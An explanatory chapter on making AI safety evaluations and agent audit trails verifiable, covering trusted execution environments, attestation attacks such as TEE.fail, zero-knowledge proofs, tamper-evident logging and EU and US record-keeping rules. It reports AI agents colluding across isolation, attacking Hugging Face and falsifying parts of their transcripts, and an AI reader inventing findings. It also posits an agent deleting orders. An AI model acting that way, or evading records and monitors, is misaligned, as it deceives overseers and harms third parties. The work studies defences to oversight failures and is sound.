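If M's test runs on the developer's computers, the developer can change a result before it is signed. Some processors can help prevent this by running a program in an isolated area that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter, then signing a statement of what ran there. Engineers call the area a trusted execution environment (TEE) and the signed statement a hardware attestation.

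If the 400 attempts ran in a TEE, the regulator wouldn't have to take the developer's word for the result, but it would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. A TEE signs statements only about what ran inside it, so it can't rule out secret rehearsals on another computer.

### What the chip signs

A modern TEE can hold a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel calls this feature TDX, and AMD calls it SEV-SNP. The chip encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the chip creates at startup and destroys at shutdown. The computer's owner can switch the virtual machine off but can see its memory only in encrypted form.

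As the TEE starts, the chip hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the test program, and links the hashes in a hash chain. The last value in the chain is called the measurement. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) calls it a tamper-evident record of what the chip has loaded, because changing any layer changes the measurement. The chip signs the measurement with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.

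*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) lists what a user should check before sending any data to a TEE. The attestation's signature must lead back to the manufacturer's certificate. The attestation must contain a random number the user has just supplied, since otherwise the operator could replay an old attestation. The measurement must match the software the user expects. The TEE also creates a new key pair at startup and includes the public key in the attestation, so that only this TEE can read data the user encrypts with that key.

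The measurement describes the software only as it was at startup. If the operating system allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the test program after the chip had signed the measurement. Software for a TEE therefore has to leave out remote login. It also needs tight limits on what it can send over the network.

### Which software has that measurement?

A regulator that receives a measurement still has to find out which software produces it. As with an ordinary package, the regulator can rebuild the software from public source code and compare the hashes. Ordinary users can rely on community members who have already checked. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of TEE software, calls this collaborative verification. Trask and colleagues add that one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose substituted software.

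But many programs don't build identically twice, because the result can include things like the time of the build. Debian, a version of Linux, needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, propose building the software inside a TEE instead:

1. The TEE starts from an open-source image and downloads the source code.
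2. It hashes the source code before doing anything else with it.
3. It builds the program in a sandbox, a walled-off area that stops malicious code in the project from interfering with the rest of the TEE.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the starting image, the hash of the source code and the finished program. The statement goes into a public log.

Hugenroth and colleagues' prototype took 42 seconds to start and made builds take about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with a stronger sandbox. It built large projects such as the Linux kernel. The researchers believe it would have prevented or at least limited the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which intruders added code to updates on the build server without changing the source code.

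This method also works if the developer doesn't want to publish the source code of the program that runs M. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a design in which one TEE builds the program and another runs audit tools on its source code. The regulator learns the program's hash and the audit's settings and verdicts, but nothing else about the code.

### Running the test inside the TEE

The model and the test questions can go into a TEE too. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. For M, it would work like this:

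1. The TEE starts and publishes an attestation with a new public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts M, and the auditor encrypts the test program and its questions, so that only the TEE can read them.
3. The TEE decrypts the files and hashes them.
4. It runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps code from either side from altering the result or the hashes.
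5. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes to the result, and the TEE publishes it in an append-only log.

With invented hashes, the log entry might contain:

```
measurement   91fa…
model         7c1e…
test          5d90…
result        2 failures in 400
```

A member of the public who later uses M can check that it is the model that was tested. The TEE that serves M fetches this entry from the log, hashes the model that the developer loads and doesn't run it if the hash isn't 7c1e…. The user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement that links the model, its test result, the prompt and the answer. This would reveal model substitution that is hard to detect with statistical tests, and a user who got a dangerous answer could prove to a regulator that the tested model produced it.

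If the model is too large for the TEE, the developer can have a TEE compress it and sign a statement that the file with one hash is a compressed version of the file with another. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the public could then accept the compressed copy's test results as an approximation of the full model's. That seems too lenient for a safety claim, because the signature proves where the copy came from but not that the full model refuses the same requests.

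### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's TEE, Nitro Enclaves, which at the time required running the model on an ordinary processor. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarization and toxic conversations. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on an ordinary processor without a TEE, and an uncompressed version on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs such models.

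| | TEE | Same number of processor cores, no TEE | GPU, no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper reports that the TEE cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. In the paper's table, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

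If each of M's 400 attempts used 1,000 tokens and M were as small as this Llama model, the test would take two and a half days in the TEE and cost about $23. On the GPU it would take 33 minutes and cost 48 cents. Even the slower test costs little compared with a red team's salaries, so cost matters less for a single evaluation than for serving millions of users.

Almost all of the delay came from the lack of a GPU. With the same number of processor cores, the TEE was only about 10% slower than no TEE. (It cost more than twice as much because the researchers had to rent a larger machine.)

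### A faithful run of a bad test

The chip's signature shows which test ran, but not whether the test was good. If the auditor's grading program mistakes prohibited answers in French for refusals, the TEE will run it as written and the chip will sign "2 of 400". An auditor who wants to please the developer could supply 400 easy questions, and the public couldn't tell because the log would contain only the test's hash. *Attestable Audit* acknowledges this limit. It takes the quality of the audit tools as given and leaves anyone relying on a verdict to decide how much to trust it.

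In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test beforehand, which makes an easy test less likely. The regulator could also publish old questions after replacing them, so outside researchers can judge how hard they were. The regulator would still need a register of runs, because a developer could repeat an attested test and submit only the best result.

Red-teaming is harder to run in a TEE than a benchmark, which has fixed questions and a program to grade the answers. A human red-teamer reads each answer and decides what to try next, and people usually do some of the grading. The TEE could still sign every answer M gave during the conversation, which would prevent the developer from changing one, but the severity of a finding would remain the red-teamer's judgment.

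### TEEs on GPUs

Newer GPUs have their own TEE features. Nvidia's H100 has its own secret key and signs its own attestation, which the processor can include in the attestation for the whole machine. The GPU and the processor encrypt the data they exchange. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes both this approach and the alternative of extending the processor's TEE to an AI chip without built-in support.

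In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues expected that a GPU version of their prototype might cut the overhead to about five times. Nvidia has published a much lower overhead, under 5% of computing speed, which Trask and colleagues cite. If Nvidia's figure held for M's test, the 33 minutes on the GPU would grow by less than two minutes. But Nvidia sells the chips, and performance can vary with the model and prompt length.

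Model size is a bigger obstacle than speed. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1,000 gigabytes, which alone would fill more than 12 H100s. The TEE would have to cover all of these GPUs and the connections between them. Trask and colleagues describe tests on groups of many GPUs as the next milestone.

Some companies already let customers use models inside TEEs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists several smaller providers, including Tinfoil, Venice and NEAR AI Cloud, and a preview from Microsoft's Azure. Their customers mainly want privacy, but the same attestations can show which model is answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, among the largest developers, Google offers virtual machines with TEEs but doesn't provide attested answers from Gemini through its API, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI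 documents such a service. So most people who use the best-known models can't yet make the last check in Schnabl and colleagues' procedure.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners tested a commercial model in a GPU-based trusted execution environment (TEE). *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the choice developers and evaluators normally face. If an evaluator sends its questions to the developer's API, the developer can see them and may train on them, even by accident. If the developer hands over the weights, somebody may steal them. A double-blind evaluation hides the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer.

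The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The prompts came from a reserve held by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts, designed to elicit harmful content relevant to Singapore.

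The nonprofit OpenMined supplied the software, PySyft, which ran in a TEE on Google's cloud with an Intel processor and one H100. Each side could request an attestation before uploading anything. Each then submitted its files and code, and the TEE ran the code only after both had approved it. The two sides also decided in advance who would receive the results.

Approving the code was difficult because each side had trade secrets in it. If a developer hid part of the program that runs its model, that part could copy the evaluator's questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues let each side black out sections of its code, while software checks that the hidden sections use only functions from an approved list. The list includes ordinary operations such as adding two grids of numbers, but nothing that can reach the network, so the evaluator can approve the hidden sections without reading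 them.

The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Gemini relied on some of Google's own functions, and replacing them with open ones would have been too much work, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that it kept to the list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the TEE's operating system and get the same hash, because each build includes secret signing keys. Attestable builds were designed for cases like this. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intended.

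MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that nobody published a safety score, so the pilot gives the public evidence about the method but not about Gemini. Only AVERI decrypted the answers from its test, its staff graded them, and Google received a confidential report. The grading therefore took place outside the TEE, and a regulator would have had to trust AVERI's grading. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI's policy is to refuse cash from leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

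The pilot was still a large step beyond the 2024 trial that OpenMined ran with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. That trial used the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side had anything to lose. Trask and colleagues say that the main burden is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than computing. An evaluator who wanted to test every new version of M this way would need standard contracts and software that lawyers and engineers had already approved.

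Real audits may also involve more than two parties. Suppose M's developer supplies the weights, one company writes the questions, another supplies a secret grading model, and the regulator decides whether the score is good enough. Designing a separate procedure for every such group would be slow and prone to error. *Cove*, a framework from 2026, lets the parties build the audit from reusable stages. Each stage runs in a TEE and produces an attestation, which the next stage can check before it uses the output. The project has published its code and a working demonstration of a confidential benchmark on Intel's TDX. It also describes more complex audits, such as one in which two parties verify each other's capabilities, but the demonstration covers only the benchmark.

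### What if someone extracts the chip's key?

A hardware attestation is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract this key from Intel processors, even fully updated ones with fully trusted status. The attack used secondhand equipment that cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

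An attacker with a stolen key can sign any attestation. M's developer could write a statement that M had failed 2 of 400 attempts in the approved test, without running the test, and the signature would be valid. The researchers also got past Nvidia's check by running programs on a GPU with no TEE protection while presenting an attestation from a different computer. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted signing keys from a program running inside the TEE. They also defeated dstack, the software that *Cove*'s demonstration uses.

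The manufacturers don't regard this as their problem to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, because SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats them as out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a software update can't change how its current chips encrypt memory. They therefore expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

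These answers are reasonable for a bank that rents a server from a cloud company it trusts, but much less reassuring when the party under suspicion owns the server. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to defeat a TEE, but TEE.fail suggests that a cloud company could do it alone. In the DeepMind pilot, Google made the model, owned the machine and helped verify the attestation. Nothing suggests that Google attacked its own hardware, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. But a regulator that suspects M's developer shouldn't accept an attestation from a machine in the developer's building.

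Other people can also gain physical access to a server. Shortly before TEE.fail, researchers published a related attack called Battering RAM, which works on older memory. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers thought it might be used by dishonest cloud employees, data center technicians, law enforcement, and anyone who can tamper with memory modules during manufacturing or shipping.

The simplest defense is to control where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that TEE users have begun to check that a server is in a secure cloud facility, and that some plan to accept only specific chips in known locations. For M, the regulator could keep a list of accepted chips and their locations, with the machines in a data center that belongs to neither the developer nor the auditor. If the regulator hosted the machine itself, it could trust the result, but the developer would have to worry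 about the regulator's technicians stealing the weights.

The audit could also use chips from several manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running it separately on each kind of TEE, so that overseers can choose which attestation to believe. If the regulator requires all the attestations to agree, a forger needs a key from every kind of TEE. But every machine holds a copy of M and the questions, so an attacker who breaks into any one of them can read both. The benefit is small if all the machines are in one building, since TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD. Servers in different places, with different operators, would be better.

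A witnessed log limits the damage, as it does with a stolen signing key, because the regulator can still rely on attestations logged before the theft. The regulator should also ask which kind of signature the chip uses. If the attestation key depends on the elliptic curves that Valsorda warns about, an attacker might be able to calculate it without touching the machine.

Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with TEEs is that the hardware is hard to audit. Outsiders can rebuild the software and compare hashes, but the lowest layers are secret and nobody can rebuild a chip. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, so an operator can't secretly change them for one victim. That helps outsiders who distrust M's developer, but not a government that suspects the manufacturer or the country where the manufacturer is based.

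### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs, and it doesn't depend on any chip. M's developer would first publish a hash of the weights. For each prompt, it would run M and produce a proof that a model whose weights have this hash gives this answer to this prompt. The regulator could check the proof on any computer, without the weights. A developer that replaced a prohibited answer with an invented refusal couldn't produce a valid proof for the refusal.

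It may seem surprising that the regulator can check a calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers, and there is a quick way to check a multiplication. Suppose the developer says that A times B equals C. The regulator picks a random column of numbers, r, and compares:

```
A × (B × r)   with   C × r
```

The two sides are always equal if C is right, and they almost certainly differ if any number in C is wrong. In the kind of arithmetic that proof systems use, where numbers wrap around at a large prime p, the chance of missing an error is at most 1/p. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, but this check takes only about 50 million. The developer has to commit to C before it learns r, since otherwise it could design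 a false C to pass.

On its own, this check would reveal the matrices to the regulator. A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to make similar checks while keeping the numbers hidden, and it also covers every other step of the calculation. The proof is fairly easy to check but takes a great deal of computation to produce. Gloria Z says that it slows a model down by several orders of magnitude, and Schnabl and colleagues say the same of an existing system for AI models. If proofs made M's 33-minute test a thousand times slower, it would take 23 days. At ten thousand times slower, it would take more than seven months, and that is for a model with only 8 billion parameters. TEEs are the more practical choice for a large model today, despite the attacks on them.

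As with spot checks of a training run, the developer could save time by publishing a hash of all 400 answers and then proving only those the regulator picked at random. If the developer had replaced seven prohibited answers with refusals, a random sample of 20 answers would have a 30% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance.

Both sides would also have to agree on a method for selecting M's words. Most models generate each word partly at random, so M might refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. Without a rule for the random numbers, the developer could repeat each prompt until M refused and then prove that M gave that answer. The regulator can prevent this by supplying the random numbers after the developer has published the hash of the weights.

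Zero-knowledge proofs also have weaknesses. Some kinds depend on elliptic curves, so Valsorda's warning applies to them too, while others need only secure hashes. A mistake in the software that checks the proofs could let a false one through. But outside experts can look for these weaknesses, because the mathematics and the checking software can both be public, and the weaknesses don't depend on who owns the building where M runs.

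## How should the audit trail of a running system be kept?

A red-team test of M lasts a few days, but M's audit trail may grow for years after release. Suppose an online shop uses M as an agent, which means that M can run commands on the shop's computers as well as answer questions. At two o'clock one morning, M deletes 3,000 customer orders. Nobody is watching, so anyone who wants to know what happened depends on the record of that command. The record passes through several stages on its way to safe storage:

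| Stage | Where the record is | How it can be lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
| M's command runs | Nowhere yet | The recorder doesn't cover this kind of command, or is too busy to record it |
| The recorder creates an entry | The computer's memory | A crash erases it, or an intruder changes it |
| The recorder writes the entry to a file | Often still in memory, because operating systems delay writing to disk | A power cut erases it |
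| The disk stores the entry | The shop's computer | Anyone with full control of the computer can edit or delete it |
| The recorder sends a copy elsewhere | The network | A broken connection holds it up |
| Another computer stores the copy | A server that accepts new entries but no changes | The server's own administrators can change it |

The tamper window is the time between an action and the moment its record reaches protected storage. During that time, whoever controls the computer may be able to remove the entry without leaving a trace. A hash chain doesn't protect entries that the software hasn't yet added to it.

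### Shortening the tamper window

The most direct remedy is synchronous writing, in which the computer stores each entry safely before it allows the action. This leaves no time after an action when its entry is still unsaved, but it is slow. Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) measured how long it takes to send data to a USB drive in *HARDLOG*. One 512-byte block took 90 microseconds, so 2,000 blocks sent one at a time would take about 181 milliseconds. Sending all 2,000 together took 4.4 milliseconds. A busy computer can produce hundreds of thousands of entries a second, so most recorders send entries in batches, sometimes tens of seconds apart.

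HardLog uses a separate recording device built from an ordinary circuit board. The computer can add entries to the device but can't change them, and only an administrator with the right key can delete them. Before the computer starts a program or changes a permission, it waits until the device has every entry so far, because attackers usually take control at such moments. It doesn't wait before more frequent events, such as reading a file, but their entries still reach the device within 15 milliseconds.

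A remote server can do the same job without special hardware. *Sealing the Window*, by Mishra and Sekar, describes WinSeal, which immediately sends each entry to a locked-down server. WinSeal grew out of their earlier recorder, which was quick on a busy computer. On an idle one, entries waited almost ten seconds on average and occasionally close to 100, because each processor core held its entries until it had more work to do. In WinSeal, any active core can send an idle core's entries.

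An AI agent might do one harmful thing and then wait for instructions, so an overseer should also check how a recorder performs when the computer is mostly idle.

| Recorder | Time before an entry reaches storage | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| auditd, the standard Linux recorder | 1 to 10 seconds under heavy load | 9.5% |
| HardLog | None for critical events, up to 15 milliseconds for others | 6.3% |
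| WinSeal | 0.7 to 5 milliseconds | 9.5% |
| WinSeal with tamper detection | 0.7 to 5 milliseconds | 15% |

The slowdowns for auditd and HardLog aren't directly comparable with those for WinSeal, because Ahmad and colleagues measured the first two and Mishra and Sekar measured WinSeal on different workloads. On Mishra and Sekar's workloads, auditd, which stores its entries on the computer's own unprotected disk, slowed programs by 40% to 350%. Slowdowns also vary widely around the averages from program to program. HardLog slowed Redis, a very fast database, by 48%, because Redis produced 313,000 entries a second.

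HardLog's 15-millisecond limit for non-critical events seemed short enough in 2022, when the best-known attack on logs took hundreds of milliseconds. Mishra and Sekar later timed more recent attacks and found that the fastest took full control of a computer in 8 to 15 milliseconds. HardLog's wait before critical events still protects against many of these attacks, but the 15-millisecond limit no longer leaves much margin. HardLog also remains a prototype. Ahmad and colleagues published its code through Microsoft, which archived it in August 2025.

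### When entries go missing

Mishra and Sekar point out that when a computer sends its log to a remote server, even a network interruption of less than a second lengthens the tamper window, because entries pile up on the computer. WinSeal can therefore also attach a message authentication code to each entry as soon as it exists. If someone then removes entries, the server's owner can tell that they are missing, but not what they contained.

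Codes like these can also cause false alarms. If a computer crashes, it may lose codes or entries still in memory, and the damaged log can look tampered with. Ahmad and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of systems that only detect tampering, since crashes are common and administrators already receive too many alerts.

Recorders can also lose entries because they can't keep up. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that existing systems lost between 31% and 98% of their log data in stress tests, while their own system, Nitro, lost almost none. Nitro was also 10 to 25 times faster than earlier systems under stress and 2 to 10 times faster in more ordinary use. It lets each processor core sign its own entries, and its entries are much shorter (24 bytes instead of 850 in one test). Nitro signs each entry before doing anything else with it, so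 nobody can secretly change the entry while it waits in memory, although an intruder can still delete it.

Published slowdowns depend heavily on how much load the researchers put on the system. The papers on two older tamper-detecting recorders reported slowdowns of around 10%, and one of them had tested a database at only 4,000 events a second. Mishra and Sekar got similar results with the papers' own settings, but measured a slowdown of about 3,000% with eight busy processor cores.

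All these tests recorded low-level operations such as opening a file. Speed matters less for a log of M's prompts, answers and commands, which would have far fewer entries because a single answer may take seconds. But the low-level log is also worth keeping, because it shows what M's commands did to the shop's files.

### Designs made for AI systems

Several designs from 2026 record what AI systems do at the level of decisions and commands. They include *AuditWeave* and Abak's AIREP, mentioned earlier, and prototypes in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) and *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026).

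| Design | What it adds | What its author measured |
|---|---|---|
| *AuditWeave* | Links from each conclusion back to the evidence behind it | 22.4 microseconds to record an event, 1.21 seconds to check 100,000 events |
| Beshane's prototype | A signed receipt that shows whether an entry is safely stored | 0.14 milliseconds per request without waiting for the disk, 16 milliseconds with waiting |
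| AIREP | Separate records of a decision, the instruction, the action and its effect | Correctness only, not speed or storage |
| *NovaFabric* | A sealed package of an agent's whole run, which others can partly replay | 65% of the expected evidence captured, at most 61.6 requests a second accepted |

Beshane examines the acknowledgment point, the moment at which a system may tell others that an entry exists. Suppose M wants to issue a refund and a policy checker approves it. If the checker replies before writing the entry, a crash in between can leave a refund with no record, which cryptography cannot fix. In Beshane's prototype, the checker can either wait until the entry is on disk before replying, or reply immediately with a receipt that marks the entry as not yet safely stored. The shop can keep the receipt and later demand the matching entry.

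Waiting for the disk reduced the prototype's capacity from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. Adding workers didn't help, because entries have to join the log one at a time. Much of the 16 milliseconds was spent queueing, since a request took about 4 milliseconds with one worker instead of four. But if M takes two seconds over each step, an extra 16 milliseconds adds less than 1%. A shop could reasonably make M wait only before actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting orders.

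AIREP deals with a different problem, which is that "the system blocked it" can mean several things. Suppose a safety filter tells M to stop deleting orders. An ordinary log might contain only the line "deletion blocked", even if the instruction arrived too late. Under AIREP, Abak would have separate records of the filter's decision, the sending of the instruction, its receipt, what the computer did, and the state of the orders afterwards. Software then compares the hash of the approved action with the hash of the action carried out. It reports any missing record and doesn't count it as a pass. An independent witness is optional, but a record can reach AIREP's highest level of assurance only if a witness has recently signed the log's latest state.

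Most of these designs are prototypes that only their authors have tested. AIREP is a partial exception, because an outside developer wrote a program to check its records and got the expected result in 17 of 18 cases. In the remaining case, the expected result was wrong. The authors are frank about the problems they found. Beshane rebuilt the prototype after the released code of an earlier version failed to reproduce the speeds in its paper. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found six defects and withdrew one measurement. *AuditWeave* detected all 2,000 alterations in its author's tests, as a hash chain should, but it still has no way to store the latest hash elsewhere.

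Tools in everyday use probably offer less protection than the prototypes. In June 2026 Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven common tools for tracing AI agents and found none that made its stored records tamper-evident.

### Keeping the recorder out of reach

The recorder and its keys should be out of reach of the system they record. M should have no account on the log server, no permission to change what the recorder covers, and no access to the keys that sign the entries. This protects against accidents as well as misconduct, since an agent told to free up disk space might delete old logs along with other files.

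The same rule should apply to the people who run M. Like forward-secure logs, HardLog, Nitro and WinSeal assume that nobody has tampered with the computer before recording begins, so they offer little protection if the shop or M's developer set up the recorder to leave things out. As with a test log, the regulator could run the log server or receive regular roots from it. The regulator could also compare the audit trail with records that somebody else keeps for their own reasons. For example, if a payment company's list has 50 refunds and M's audit trail has 47, something is missing.

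### Deleting personal data

An append-only log conflicts with any duty to delete personal data. Suppose a customer tells M about a medical condition and later asks the shop to erase the conversation. If the shop removes the entry from the log, the hashes no longer match, and an overseer can't easily tell a lawful deletion from tampering.

One remedy, as with a public log, is to record only a hash of the conversation and keep the text in a database, where the shop can delete it. The shop must add random data before hashing, because a computer that tries ten million phone numbers a second could otherwise test all ten billion ten-digit ones against the hash in 17 minutes. The shop should store the random data with the conversation and delete both together.

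Another remedy is to encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key and keep the keys outside the log. To erase a customer's data, the shop destroys that customer's key. The encrypted text stays in the log, so every hash still matches, but nobody can read the text. This works well when the log has many copies, because the shop doesn't have to find them all. But it must destroy every copy of the key, including those in backups, and the text could become readable again if someone broke the encryption. Whether encrypted text or a leftover hash counts as deleted is a legal question, and other laws may require the shop to keep some records for a minimum period.

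Both remedies give the shop a way to destroy embarrassing evidence. It could destroy the key to the conversation in which M gave dangerous advice and claim that the customer had asked for this. The log should therefore record each deletion separately, with the date, the reason and the person who approved it. An overseer could compare these entries with the requests customers sent. The shop should also check for open investigations before it destroys anything.

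### How much detail to keep

A detailed audit trail is also a security risk. M's commands may contain passwords, and its conversations may contain the shop's business secrets, so a thief who copies the log gets both. Beshane's prototype avoids this by storing hashes of prompts instead of the prompts. But if M deletes 3,000 orders, an investigator will want to read what someone asked M to do, and a hash is useful only if the shop still has the text.

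*NovaFabric* removes secrets and adds a signed statement that it has done so, without revealing what they were. In a test, it removed all 14 types of password and key that the author had planted, and left alone nine harmless strings that looked similar. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and was run after the rules for finding secrets had been fixed. A signed statement can't show that the removed text was really a password and not something incriminating.

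It would be safer to keep the full text encrypted, give investigators access when they need it, and publish much less. OpenAI took roughly this approach in the investigation of an attack by its agents, showing outside researchers the agents' complete reasoning but allowing them to publish only thirty word-for-word extracts.

### What investigators needed after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According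 to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also worked with the security company CrowdStrike to check its own key findings.

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After they reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, they would have missed most of these transcripts.

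To find out how much was still missing from their transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages, but only a little over 90% of the activity, because many transcripts had gaps. Some gaps arose when the agents' computing environments reset and erased recent history. This check was possible only because the messages and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

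Each transcript also had only an approximate start and end time, and didn't record when each action happened. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times in the time available, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A recorder that stamps every entry with the time would have saved them this work.

METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that held it, so METR couldn't rule out that someone had altered the messages in a way that mattered, though it thinks this unlikely. If OpenAI had taken a hash of the board on July 13 and stored it out of the agents' reach, the investigators could have checked whether the older messages had changed.

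Even complete records would have been too long for a person to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At an average of two million, one person reading full time would need about 65 years to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, with about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

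METR warns against relying too much on this analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent's behavior was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR did not notice the model lying about the records, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. METR also says the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

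Future investigators could have a model from another company read the same transcripts and examine any disagreements. If the developer refuses to send its transcripts to a competitor, the investigators could run an open-weight model on a computer at the developer's offices. They could also plant invented incidents in copies of the transcripts to measure how many the AI reader misses. The investigators could read a random sample of the transcripts themselves, too.

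The investigators had no access to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. They could read what the agents had done but couldn't test whether the model would do it again. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. The shop's audit trail wouldn't be enough for such an investigation of M. The developer would also need to keep the exact version that deleted the orders, along with its system prompt and settings, until the investigation is over.

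## What do laws and standards require of these records?

Whether a developer has to keep the version of M that deleted the orders, or any other record, depends on where it does business and what people use M for. The table covers the EU's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice, two US state laws (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act), and, for comparison, 21 CFR Part 11, the US rules on electronic records that drug companies have had to follow since 1997. Where an EU fine has two figures, the higher one is normally the limit.

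| Rule | Which records | How long | Protection against alteration | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs of the system in use; technical documentation, including test logs | Logs 6 months, documentation 10 years | Not mentioned for logs; someone must sign test reports | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue for not keeping them; €7.5 million or 1% for misleading answers |
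| EU code of practice | Model documentation, evaluations and their results, serious incidents | 10 years, or 5 for incidents | Against "unintended alterations", for model documentation | €15 million or 3%, under the AI Act |
| SB 53 | Published summaries of risk assessments | 5 years, but only for redacted text | None | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
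| 21 CFR Part 11 | Electronic records that other drug rules require, and an audit trail of changes | As long as the record itself | Yes | No fine of its own; regulators can block the drug and prosecutors can bring charges |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that grade students or decide who gets a loan. The online shop's use of M probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but if M's developer also sold a tool built on M to rank job applicants, that tool would.

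Under Article 12, the hiring tool must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, lists the purposes of these logs: detecting risks and major changes to the system, helping the developer monitor it after release, and helping the employer monitor its use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result.

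Articles 19 and 26 require the developer and the employer to keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the tool's purpose calls for it. Data protection law can change this period. If a rejected applicant sues after eight months, both companies may already have deleted the log, perhaps lawfully.

These logs cover the tool in use. Records of M's 400 red-team attempts would belong in the technical documentation, which Article 18 requires the developer to keep for ten years from the day the tool goes on the market. An annex lists its contents, including test logs and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". This is the closest the Act comes to protecting an evaluation result, but it doesn't require a digital signature, and the person who signs may be the manager who wants M released. It's unclear whether the documentation must include a run that the developer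 abandoned without writing a report.

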